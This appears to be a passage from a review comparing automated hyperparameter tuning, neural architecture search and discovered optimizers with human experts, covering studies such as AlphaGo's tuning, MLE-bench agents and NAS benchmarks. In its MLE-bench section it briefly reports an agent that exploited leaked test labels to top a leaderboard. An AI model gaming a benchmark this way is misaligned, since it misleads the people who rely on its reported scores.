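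Snoek and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, though not on a neural network. The researchers who developed a method for finding topics in documents had tuned its three learning settings on a grid of 288 configurations, each of which took five to ten hours to train. Snoek's team repeated the grid on a new collection of Wikipedia articles, then used Bayesian optimization on the same articles to search any values within the same ranges. Bayesian optimization found significantly better settings in a fraction of the trials. However, this tested the algorithm against a fixed grid that people had designed, not against a person who could react to results.

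Bergstra and colleagues ran a different comparison on CIFAR-10. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng had shown in 2011 that a network with a single layer of image features could compete with deeper ones, given the right settings. Bergstra's team included this design, along with many others, in a space of over 200 hyperparameters, which they searched with TPE and with random search.

| Method | Configurations tried | Test accuracy |
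|---|---|---|
| Hand tuning by Coates and Ng | not recorded | 79.1% |
| TPE | 800 | 78.8% |
| Random search | 2,000 | 76.6% |

The margin of error on each accuracy is 0.8 points, so TPE and the experts effectively tied. TPE took roughly 24 hours on six GPUs to find a configuration very similar to the one Coates and Ng had found. Random search fell 2.5 points short with two and a half times as many trials, which suggests that good configurations were rare in such a large search space.

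However, Bergstra's team already knew that the search space contained settings as good as the best published ones, because they had built it from successful earlier designs. Experts had already worked out that a single layer could be enough, so TPE only had to find that answer among the options people had supplied. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can take over adjusting a known design, but much weaker evidence that it can invent one.

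Bergstra and colleagues concede that inventors who tune their own systems can also quickly diagnose unexpected behaviour by looking at internal statistics. TPE uses only the final score of each trial.

### How much the tuner matters

Each of these contests compared an algorithm with one person or team, so the outcome depended partly on who that was. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, measured how much tuners differ. They asked 31 people to tune SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, to sort photographs into ten classes. Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months, and 11 had more. The researchers called this last group experts, although nine months is a low threshold for that term.

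Participants controlled 15 hyperparameters through a web page. They had to choose the number of epochs, the batch size (how many images the network processes per update), the loss function and the optimizer. The other 11 started at common default values. Participants could watch the loss during training and cancel runs that looked poor. They had 120 minutes and used identical hardware and random seeds. The researchers didn't reveal the name of the data set or the design of the network, so nobody could rely on knowledge of either. Afterwards, the researchers trained each person's final choice ten times with different seeds and measured its accuracy on 500 test images.

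More experienced people tended to reach higher final accuracy. The rank correlation between experience and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means the two orderings agree exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Experts also needed fewer tries to reach 25% and 50% accuracy.

Part of the experienced participants' skill was knowing which settings to leave alone. Most people with some experience began with all the optional settings at their defaults, and everyone who began this way ended above 50% accuracy. Beginners more often changed optional settings immediately. Less experienced participants also more often said they were guessing when they gave reasons for their choices.

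The study didn't compare the participants with a search algorithm, so it can't show whether experts beat algorithms. The researchers did train 320 random configurations, which averaged 41.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for the participants' final choices. But a random search returns the best configuration it tries, so the average understates its result. The participants submitted 463 configurations, or about 15 each. Fifteen random draws have a 54% chance of including one of the best 5% of configurations and a 79% chance of including one of the best 10%. A random search of that size might well have matched many of the participants.

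Anand and colleagues used Levene's test and concluded that beginners, intermediates and experts all differed significantly. The test compares how widely results are spread within each group, not their averages, so it supports the claim that experts are more consistent. The evidence that they are more accurate comes from the rank correlation. The study used only one network and one set of images, so that correlation may differ in strength on other tasks.

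Even the experts' accuracies differed by up to five percentage points, more than the three-point gap between algorithm and expert that Snoek and colleagues reported on a different data set. An algorithm that beats one expert by three points might therefore have lost to another.

No study since 2020 seems to have made the missing comparison, in which several experienced people and an algorithm tune the same network on equal budgets. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020) comes closest in form. It reports that 21 people scored significantly higher than standard Bayesian optimization at finding the high points of mathematical functions. However, the people could see the true function on the screen alongside the program's current model of it, and people tuning a network cannot see the true function.

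### Tuning AlphaGo

Algorithms should be most likely to beat experts at tuning where the experts have little experience. One example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to explore sequences of moves. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018), its developers applied Bayesian optimization to the settings used during play, not to those for training the networks, because they already had fairly reliable ways to tune the networks but knew less about tuning the search. These settings aren't hyperparameters in the sense of values fixed before training, but the tuning problem is similar.

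They had first tried tuning one setting at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games between the altered program and a fixed version, or 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. With Bayesian optimization, they played only 50 games per configuration. A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a single trial gives only a rough estimate of a configuration's strength. The statistical model accounts for this noise and combines evidence from neighbouring configurations.

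The gains were large. In two rounds of development before the Lee Sedol match, tuning between three and ten search settings raised the program's win rate against its untuned version from the 50% expected between identical programs to 63.2% and 64.4%. The abstract gives a higher figure of 66.5%, but according to the detailed results, this came from separately tuning a formula for dividing thinking time between moves, tested against a version that always took 30 seconds per move. All these games were against earlier settings of the same program, so the win rates don't measure improvement against other players.

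The best values for AlphaGo's settings differed greatly from those its developers had found by hand. Many settings also depended on each other, so tuning them one at a time, or sometimes even in pairs, could not have reached the best combination. Automated tuning had the greatest advantage for versions that played very fast to generate training data, because they needed unusual settings for which nobody had a good starting guess. Tuning four important versions raised their ratings by 129 to 300 Elo points. A gain of 300 points corresponds to winning about 85% of games against the earlier version.

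People still contributed during the search. One formula weighted the value network, which judged positions, against quick simulated games. Two of its coefficients depended so strongly on each other that hand tuning had failed, and they were hard even for the algorithm to tune. The developers noticed in a plot of the results that all the good combinations gave nearly the same weight around move 150. They rewrote the formula around that move, which removed the dependence. Over successive versions, the optimizer gave the value network more weight, which eventually led the team to drop the simulated games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the hyperparameters of the successor program AlphaGo Zero also came from Bayesian optimization, and AlphaZero reused them.

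The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out how much time or computing the hand tuning took. It does show that an algorithm could find large improvements in a program that a highly skilled team had already tuned.

### Competitions that people and programs entered

Public competitions prevent either side from choosing a weak opponent, and the organisers hold the test data. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, gives all entrants the same training data and ranks their predictions on hidden test data. But entrants prepare the data themselves, choose their own models and often combine several, so their rankings depend on more than tuning.

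*An End-to-End AutoML Solution for Tabular Data at KaggleDays* (Lu, 2019) describes an automated system that Google entered in a one-day Kaggle event in San Francisco in 2019. 74 teams of up to three people had 8.5 hours to predict manufacturing defects from measurements of car parts. Google's system constructed input features, searched over architectures and hyperparameters, and combined the best models. It led for most of the day and finished a close second, ahead of many highly ranked Kaggle competitors.

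This result was impressive, but Google probably used more computing than the human teams. Its solution took an hour on 2,500 processors. A team of three with a 16-processor machine each would have had about 408 processor-hours over the whole event, less than a sixth as much. The winners, Erkut Aykutlug and Mark Peng, used a standard program that builds decision trees and concentrated on inventing useful features. Kaggle later found that merging the winners' models with Google's could have produced a better entry, so the two sets of models had captured partly different patterns in the data.

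Other systems succeeded without much searching. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) introduced AutoGluon-Tabular, a program that trains models on tabular data with a single line of code. In two popular Kaggle competitions, it beat 99% of the participating data scientists after four hours of training on the raw data. Both contests had already closed, so the program was compared with final scores, and participants could not respond. AutoGluon mainly works by training many different models and combining their predictions in several layers. Its developers found this a better use of training time than looking for the single best model. Its placings therefore show the strength of automation as a whole but are little evidence for hyperparameter search, which the program largely avoids.

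### Language-model agents on MLE-bench

The largest comparison with human competitors is now MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions that OpenAI released in 2024. It tests language-model agents, which write and run the entire training program. An agent usually has 24 hours per competition, and its main score is the percentage of competitions in which it would have earned at least a bronze medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in Kaggle's largest competitions and the top 40% in small ones. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), experienced engineers could solve 22 of the tasks in under two hours each, 38 in two to ten hours, and the other 15 in more than ten hours.

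The best system in the original paper, *MLE-Bench* (2024), earned medals in 16.9% of the contests. *Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 70.7% within 24 hours, matching the best previous result under the standard time limit, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. Its agent also beat the median human entrant in 84% of the contests.

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, report medals in 80.0% of the contests, but for each task they counted the attempt with the best official score among those that passed an integrity check. This amounts to choosing on the test data, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. They also ran up to eight experiments at once on each task, each on its own GPU. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, earned medals in 73.3% of the contests on the same machines.

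| System | Date | Hours per task | Contests with a medal | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 16.9% | average of repeated runs |
| MLEvolve | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3% | average of repeated runs |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 24 (36 for five tasks) | 73.3% | one run |
| Praxist | August 2026 | 24 (36 for five tasks) | 80.0% | best attempt by official score |
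| Pro2 Agent | November 2026 | 24 | 70.7% | one run |
| Pro2 Agent | November 2026 | 48 | 76.0% | one run |

One medal changes the total by 1.3 percentage points, so the five-point gap between Pro2 Agent's two results equals four medals. The benchmark's maintainers recommend at least three runs because agents' results vary a good deal between runs. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little, but the rise since 2024 is far too large to be noise.

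The medals give only a loose comparison between agents and people. Kaggle doesn't release its hidden test data, so the maintainers split the public training data into new training and test sets. An agent's score on the new test set is compared with human scores on the original one. Some of the contests date from 2013, and agents can use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when people entered. Pro2 Agent also searches the web and the research literature before it designs a solution.

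Some tasks have flaws that make a high score easy. The *mle bench* leaderboard page lists several whose files reveal the answers, including one about requests for free pizza in which a single field shows the outcome. By early 2026 the top entry on that page scored 77.8%, but it carried a warning that its developers had acknowledged their agent exploited leaked test labels. The best entries without that warning scored 61.3%.

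Medals are also a crude measure of skill. On one task, identifying cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams had perfect scores. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a score of 0.99996 out of 1 on this task ranks at about the 88th percentile and earns no medal. In its own experiments on 17 tasks, 17 of the 31 gold medals came from a single task. Medal thresholds also affected the comparison between Praxist and Claude Code. Praxist won five more medals, but of the 70 tasks where both had a raw score, Claude Code's was better on 36 and Praxist's on 33.

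These results leave little doubt that agents can now compete with good Kaggle entrants on many complete machine-learning tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents or people tune better, because an entrant can win a medal with mediocre hyperparameters by choosing a good pretrained model, preparing the data better or combining models.

The developers of Pro2 Agent ran a controlled experiment that helps separate the effect of the starting design from that of later improvement. On the 22 easiest tasks, they compared their full agent, which first studied the data, the computing limits and the literature, with a simpler one that used the same language models but went straight to writing and revising code. The full agent's first complete solution, before any revision based on scores, earned medals in 57.6% of the contests, and its best solution after five evaluated attempts did so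 in 66.7%. The simpler agent started at 12.1% and reached 30.3% after five attempts. Feedback from trials helped both agents, but five attempts were far too few for the simpler one to make up for its poor start.

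## Architecture search benchmarks and the controlled tests that followed

The experiment with Pro2 Agent suggests that a good starting design can matter more than the search that follows. Architecture search raises the same issue on a larger scale. Between 2016 and 2019, networks designed by search programs set a series of records in image recognition. People had still chosen the building blocks, most of the overall layout and the training recipe, and any of these could have produced the gains, so the records alone didn't show that programs had become better designers than people. Other researchers then varied one factor at a time to find out where the gains came from.

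### The record-setting networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) had their controller design convolutional networks for the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each layer, it chose the filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across an image, and which earlier layers to take input from. The search trained 12,800 networks and found one with a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer of this network themselves, and the error fell to 3.65%.

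Zoph and Le's searched network had an error of 3.65%, against 3.74% for the best comparable human-designed network, a version of DenseNet. That is a difference of nine images in a test set of 10,000. A newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, but Zoph and Le set it aside because it saved parameters with a type of layer that their network didn't use. When both networks had about 7 million parameters, DenseNet had the lower error, 4.10% against 4.47%. People had also fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image in the searched network, and they ran a small grid search over the training settings after the architecture search. Still, a program that started from simple layers had come within about a percentage point of the best human design.

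The same method did better on language. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that language networks of the time applied to each word in turn. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text used to compare language models, networks built from the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier network. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. Zoph and Le also ran random search here for comparison, and the controller's best cells outperformed those from random search.

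Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) next searched a smaller space in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. They fixed the overall layout by hand as a stack of repeated cells, and the program designed only the cells. They also chose which operations the program could use, picking ones that were common in published networks. After searching on CIFAR-10, they stacked more copies of the best cell to build NASNet-A for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 82.7% of the test photographs correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published human design. SENet, a human design that was still unpublished, had also reached 82.7%, but it needed about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per image. Among networks small enough for phones, NASNet-A scored 74.0% and the best human design in the comparison scored 70.9%.

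The record on CIFAR-10 depended on the training recipe. Cutout, a form of data augmentation, blanks out a random square in each training image.

| Network | Designed by | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | people | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| Newer DenseNet | people | 25.6 million | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le's widened network | search, then people | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| Shake-Shake | people | 26.2 million | 2.86% |
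| NASNet-A | search within a fixed layout | 27.6 million | 2.97% |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | people | 26.2 million | 2.56% |
| NASNet-A with cutout | search within a fixed layout | 27.6 million | 2.40% |

NASNet-A was better than the human design only with cutout; without it, the human design was slightly better. NASNet-A also benefited from a new form of regularization its developers invented while training it. An older version of the technique had not worked well on these networks.

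Zoph and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with random search, using the same amount of computing for each. The best network from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point better than the best from random search. They measured this gap after only 20 epochs, however, and it may shrink with full training. They noted that the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work and concluded that random search was hard to beat in a search space as well constructed as theirs.

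In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues used evolution to search almost the same space as NASNet, and their AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists average CIFAR-10 errors of 2.55% for a small AmoebaNet and 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size. Two very different search methods had therefore produced networks with nearly equal error rates from almost the same space.

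EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced in 2019, combined a searched network with a hand-designed scaling rule. The search produced only the smallest member of the family, B0, which reached about 77% accuracy on ImageNet. To build the larger networks, Tan and Le multiplied depth by 1.2^*φ*, layer width by 1.1^*φ* and image resolution by 1.15^*φ*, using constants they found with a small grid search. Computation grows roughly in proportion to depth, width squared and resolution squared, so each unit of *φ* multiplies it by about 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.9. The largest network, B7, reached about 84%, a seven-point gain over B0 that involved no further architecture search. The rule also raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a human-designed network, from 76.0% to 78.8%, compared with 78.1% when similar computation was spent on depth alone.

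### Random search with a fair chance

If the search rule is responsible for a method's results, it should clearly beat random choice within the same space. Early comparisons used weak random baselines. On Penn Treebank, "Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" compared ENAS, the reinforcement-learning method that introduced weight sharing, with a single random architecture. "DARTS: Differentiable Architecture Search" used the best of eight.

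Li and Talwalkar built two stronger baselines in the DARTS search space. The first was random search with early stopping, which used a version of successive halving designed for many machines. It tried over 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10. The second was random search with weight sharing, which used a supernet to score thousands of architectures and then trained the best ones separately.

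| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | Average CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Random search with weight sharing, a better baseline, removed most of DARTS's apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Penn Treebank. Neither result is very stable. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with new seeds, its perplexity on Penn Treebank rose from 55.5 to 56.5, and its CIFAR-10 error averaged 2.92% over six runs. DARTS therefore probably kept a small lead on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar also adjusted the random search's settings during their experiments and, by their own description, ranked its CIFAR-10 candidates on the test set, which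 makes its result look slightly better than it should.

None of the 12 architecture-search papers checked from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019 supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported the best architecture from what was presumably a single search, so readers couldn't tell a good method from a lucky run.

In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an even weaker baseline. They ran DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, ten times each and compared the results with architectures drawn at random, one per run, with no search. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures had an average validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. The results of all three search methods varied far more between runs than those of the random draws.

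On CIFAR-10 all three methods beat random choice, but by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues summarise this as no significant improvement, but their own statistical tests gave p-values of 0.01 or less for ENAS and NAO. Those two gains were probably real, though tiny for methods presented as a way to automate network design.

These results could mean that people had filled the search space with good architectures, leaving little to find, or that the space contained much better architectures and the search programs missed them. To find out which, researchers needed a space in which they already knew the quality of every architecture.

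### Tabulated search spaces and weight sharing

For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every architecture in a search space in advance. Each architecture is a stack of identical cells, and a cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections. The inner nodes can use convolutions of two sizes or max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. According to *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020), the team trained each of the 423,624 architectures on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs, for a total of about 5.1 million training runs. Anyone can now simulate a search by looking up these results, and can repeat it with many seeds using almost no computation.

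Yu and colleagues used the table to rank the architectures each method found. The best from ten runs of NAO ranked 19,552nd, the best from DARTS 57,079th and the best from ENAS 96,939th. Ten random draws would have had a 38% chance of matching or beating NAO's best result, a 76% chance for DARTS's and a 93% chance for ENAS's.

The main cause was weight sharing. Yu and colleagues trained a supernet, ranked up to 200 architectures by their accuracy with shared weights, and compared that ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the full space, tau averaged 0.195, which means the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was better in smaller versions of the space, where fewer architectures shared each weight, with a tau of 0.441 for cells of three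 nodes. For a set of 32 recurrent cells on Penn Treebank, tau was essentially zero.

Yu and colleagues then let NAO and ENAS use the true accuracies from the table. Both improved greatly, and their best architectures ranked 3,543rd and 4,610th, respectively. This shows that the two methods could learn from reliable scores, but it's weaker evidence that they beat random search, because each run could look up many results while the random policy still got only one draw. By the random-search formula, about 83 random draws from the table would have a 50% chance of matching NAO's improved result.

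The good candidates in the table also differ little in accuracy. The best architecture reaches 95.06%, the 3,543rd reaches 94.11% and the 19,552nd reaches 93.33%. The top 1% of the space is therefore within about one percentage point of the best, and the top 5%, which 59 random draws will usually reach, is within about two. The average over the whole space is only 90.93% because some architectures are very bad, so avoiding those is easy and worthwhile. To improve on that, a search program has to find the better networks among thousands that are nearly equal.

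*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) added a second table, which covers 15,625 cells on three image datasets and also suits methods that share weights. Both tables are still in use, for example among the test problems for Bayesian optimization in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). They are convenient for comparing search rules but cover only small image networks with one training recipe, so a rule may do well on them because of features of those search spaces.

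### How much the training recipe adds

A search method can also get credit for gains that come from how its chosen architectures are trained. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, controlled for this in eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained both groups with that method's training recipe. The difference between the two groups' average results measures what the search itself contributed.

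On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over random choice from the eight methods was 0.69 percentage points. Some gains were larger on other collections. StacNAS, for example, improved on random choice by almost 3% on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, but ENAS did more than 3% worse than random choice there. Random architectures did better in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and collection, and only PDARTS beat them on all five collections. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers had mostly tuned their methods' settings on CIFAR-10, so the settings may not have suited other images.

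The training recipe had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with several recipes. Average accuracy was over three points higher with the fullest recipe than with the plainest. Among other changes, the fullest recipe added cutout, stronger augmentation and more channels, and extended training from 600 epochs to 1,500. With it, the best of the eight architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. The same techniques gave similar results on ResNet-50, a hand-designed network from years earlier.

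To measure the spread within the DARTS space, they trained 214 random architectures with the usual recipe. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48. Two sets of full training runs therefore rank a pair of architectures in the same order only about three times in four, which is too noisy for any search rule to reliably pick the best one.

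Early stopping and small proxies can also misrank architectures. DARTS searches with a stack of eight cells but builds the final network from 20, and the change in depth alone moved some architectures by up to 18 places in a ranking of 32. When Li and Talwalkar compared the winners of four DARTS searches, the one that led after 100 epochs was last after 600.

### Networks with random connections

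If a random architecture from a human-designed space does nearly as well as a searched one, the next step is to remove more of the human design. In 2019 Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, connected the parts of a network at random, using methods from graph theory developed for other purposes. The most successful, the Watts–Strogatz model, places nodes in a ring and connects each to its nearest neighbours. Then, with a fixed probability, it moves the far end of each connection to a random node. Xie and colleagues made every node the same simple convolution and stacked several such graphs to form a network.

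Three of Xie and colleagues' randomly wired networks scored 79.1%, 79.1% and 79.0% on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, which uses about the same amount of arithmetic. Random search would have kept the best network, but they reported the average over five, which was 79.0%. The standard deviation was only 0.17, so accuracy depended little on which random wiring was used.

The comparison with ResNet-50 was not quite fair, and some of the random networks' two-point lead may have come from their size and training. They had 31.9 million parameters, about a quarter more than ResNet-50's 25.6 million. Xie and colleagues also regularized them differently, in part by removing a random connection at some training steps. They gave ResNet-50 an updated learning-rate schedule and one other improvement, but not this regularization.

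The comparison with phone-sized searched networks is more informative. Xie and colleagues matched the training length of earlier architecture-search papers, and their random networks averaged 74.7%, compared with 74.0% for NASNet-A, 73.1% for DARTS and 75.7% for the best AmoebaNet. ShuffleNet v2, a human design, scored 74.9%. At the largest scale, searched networks were ahead by about a point, but they used 50% more arithmetic and trained for at least 2.5 times as many epochs.

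Wiring still matters. Networks from the worst random model averaged 70.7%, about three points below the best model, while networks from the same model usually differed by only a few tenths of a point. Xie and colleagues had chosen the model and its one or two settings by trial and error. In their view, designers had moved from designing networks to designing the process that generates them, which is still human work.

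### Older designs with better training

In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found that automated tuning of training settings eliminated the advantage Zoph and Le had reported for their searched cell in language modelling. They used a tuning service to find good settings for the LSTM, the standard human-designed recurrent cell, which dates from 1997. An LSTM network with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank. Zoph and Le had reported 64.0 for their searched cell at about the same size and 62.4 at more than twice the size. The LSTM still performed better when Melis's team tuned the searched cell in the same way.

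Later searches produced better cells, but human designs also kept improving. Li and Talwalkar list an LSTM with better regularization at 57.3, or 56.3 after automated tuning. They list another with a new output layer at 54.4, which is better than every searched cell in their comparison.

In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in image networks for phones when they retrained several published networks with the same training recipe. MobileNetV2, a human design, rose from its published 72.0% on ImageNet to 73.3%. MnasNet, which a search program had found by training thousands of candidates without weight sharing, stayed at 74.5%. Its lead fell from 2.5 points to 1.2, so about half of it had come from the recipe. MnasNet also took about 9% longer to process an image, which may account for some of the rest.

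Irwan Bello and colleagues ran the same test on EfficientNet in 2021. They updated the training of ResNet-200, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% without changing the architecture. Two small, well-known changes to the layers added another 1.2 points. With a new scaling rule, their family of ResNets matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's chips, although the ResNets had more parameters and did more arithmetic. The search for EfficientNet had counted arithmetic operations, which were a poor guide to speed on those chips.

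Also in 2021, Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou trained an unchanged ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy. This was 3.3 points higher than the figure Xie and colleagues had used for the same network, and higher than the average of their randomly wired networks. But the new recipe trained for 600 epochs instead of 100, and the random networks might have gained from it too.

Better training was only part of the explanation. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time, borrowing ideas from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A newer training recipe raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. A long series of architecture changes, made by people rather than automated search, then raised it to 82.0% with only slightly more arithmetic. The architecture changes therefore contributed more than the recipe. The resulting network, ConvNeXt,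 is good evidence that the narrow range of accuracies in the DARTS space is a feature of that space, since better architectures existed outside it.

In 2020 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues designed the RegNet family of networks partly by search and partly by hand. They drew hundreds of random networks from a very broad space, trained them briefly and studied which features the good ones shared. They then narrowed the space by hand and repeated the process. The final space has about 10^8 possible networks, down from about 10^18, and their layer widths follow a simple, roughly linear rule. The rule was also useful at network sizes they had not searched. When both families received the same, fairly plain training, EfficientNet was better at the smallest sizes, while RegNet was better at larger ones and ran up to five times faster on GPUs.

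### Larger and harder spaces

Bender and colleagues defended search against these criticisms. They pointed out that most of the negative results came from small data sets and heavily restricted search spaces, and that a search may fail only because someone implemented or tuned a difficult algorithm badly. They built a new weight-sharing system, TuNAS, and tested it on ImageNet in three search spaces of increasing size. Every network had to run at close to a fixed speed, as a phone or a self-driving car might require.

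The experiment met most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Bender and colleagues trained all the final networks with nearly the same settings and repeated each whole search five times. Random search sampled only networks of the required speed, and its 50 trials took two to three times as much computing as one TuNAS search. The table gives test accuracies.

| Search space | Possible architectures | Random search, 50 trials | TuNAS | Best earlier network of similar speed |
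|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | about 10^21 | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | about 10^28 | 73.2% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| Modelled on MobileNetV3 | about 10^43 | 73.5% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

TuNAS beat random search by one point in the smallest space and by about two in the others. Increasing random search to 250 trials still left it 0.7 to 1.7 points behind in validation accuracy. Larger spaces left more room to improve on random sampling because they contained more poor networks. The average random architecture had a validation accuracy of 74.1% in the smallest space and 71.7% in the largest.

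This is strong evidence that search can beat random choice on a realistic problem, but it's less clear that the search rule was responsible. Bender's team trained each random candidate separately for 90 epochs, without the early stopping or weight sharing that Li and Talwalkar had shown to greatly improve random search. TuNAS could therefore have won partly because weight sharing let it consider far more candidates with the same compute, and random search with weight sharing might have come closer.

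TuNAS also suggests that the failures of weight sharing were partly due to engineering. For the first quarter of each search, it trains the shared weights without updating the controller, and randomly switches on extra operations and filters so that no part of the supernet is undertrained. In the enlarged space, this warm-up raised the final accuracy from 74.6% to 75.3%, a third of the system's lead over random search.

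TuNAS compares less favourably with earlier networks, beating the best of them by half a point at most and only matching it in the largest search space. However, most of those networks came from earlier searches, so beating them is not the same as beating human designers. MobileNetV2, the only one designed entirely by people, scored 73.4% in the same tests and was about 8% faster than the networks TuNAS found.

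### Dividing the credit

The training recipe mattered more than the search rule on CIFAR-10, but neither accounts for a fixed share of the improvement, because the gain from each depends on the rest of the setup. Even a perfect search rule can add little when nearly every architecture in the space is good, but a rule can add two points of accuracy or more when the space contains many poor architectures, as the larger TuNAS spaces did.

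The search space's contribution is harder to measure, but several experiments changed the space directly. Yang and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen operations in the DARTS space with cruder ones, and the average accuracy of random architectures fell by only 0.18 points. The choice of operations therefore mattered little, and they attribute the space's success mainly to how its designers had laid out the cells. They also found that random architectures from different methods' spaces, each trained with its own recipe, differed much more in accuracy than searched and random architectures from the same space. Much of the apparent difference between search algorithms therefore came from their spaces and training recipes.

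Layer widths mattered more than operations. Several well-known methods, including ENAS and DARTS, leave widths for people to set, usually by doubling the number of filters whenever the image shrinks. When Bender and colleagues imposed simple doubling rules and searched for everything else, accuracy was 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than with carefully chosen widths. That loss is as large as the search rule's gain over random choice in the smallest space.

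People wrote those careful widths into the ProxylessNAS space by hand, but modelled them on MnasNet, which had been found by a search that used more compute. Part of the training recipe also came from a search, since reinforcement learning produced the strong augmentation in Yang's fullest version. Some of the knowledge that people build into search spaces and recipes therefore comes from earlier searches, and later networks benefit from it even when their designers run no search.

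## Discovered and learned optimizers under equal tuning

In the controlled tests of architecture search, much of the improvement came from the training recipe. The optimizer is a central part of that recipe, and researchers have also tried to automate its design. Some have searched for a better formula, and others have replaced the formula with a trained neural network. Both approaches have produced optimizers that work, but the large gains first reported for them have mostly not held up in later comparisons with hand-designed rules.

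### What an optimizer does

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, is the basic update rule without weight decay, with the gradient *g* computed on a small batch of examples:

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

All weights share the learning rate *η*, although their gradients can differ in size by large factors. AdamW corrects for this by keeping two running averages for every weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, its rule is

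*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*) − *ηδw*

*δ* is the weight decay, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has a steady gradient of 1, *m*/√*v* is about 1 for both, so both move by about *η* per step. If a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, *m* stays close to zero, so the weight moves by only about a twentieth of *η* per step. The constants 0.9 and 0.999 are common defaults, and a careful tuner adjusts them too.

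### Lion, a formula found by program search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, treated the optimizer as a short program and searched for a better one. They used the same kind of evolution as AmoebaNet, starting from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one line, drawing on 45 mathematical functions. They scored programs by using them to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days.

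Random search did badly here, unlike in architecture search. The best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW, because very few programs in this space work well. Evolution also beat a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even though Chen and colleagues gave that search four times as much compute. On these small tasks, the improvement came from the formula and not just from better settings.

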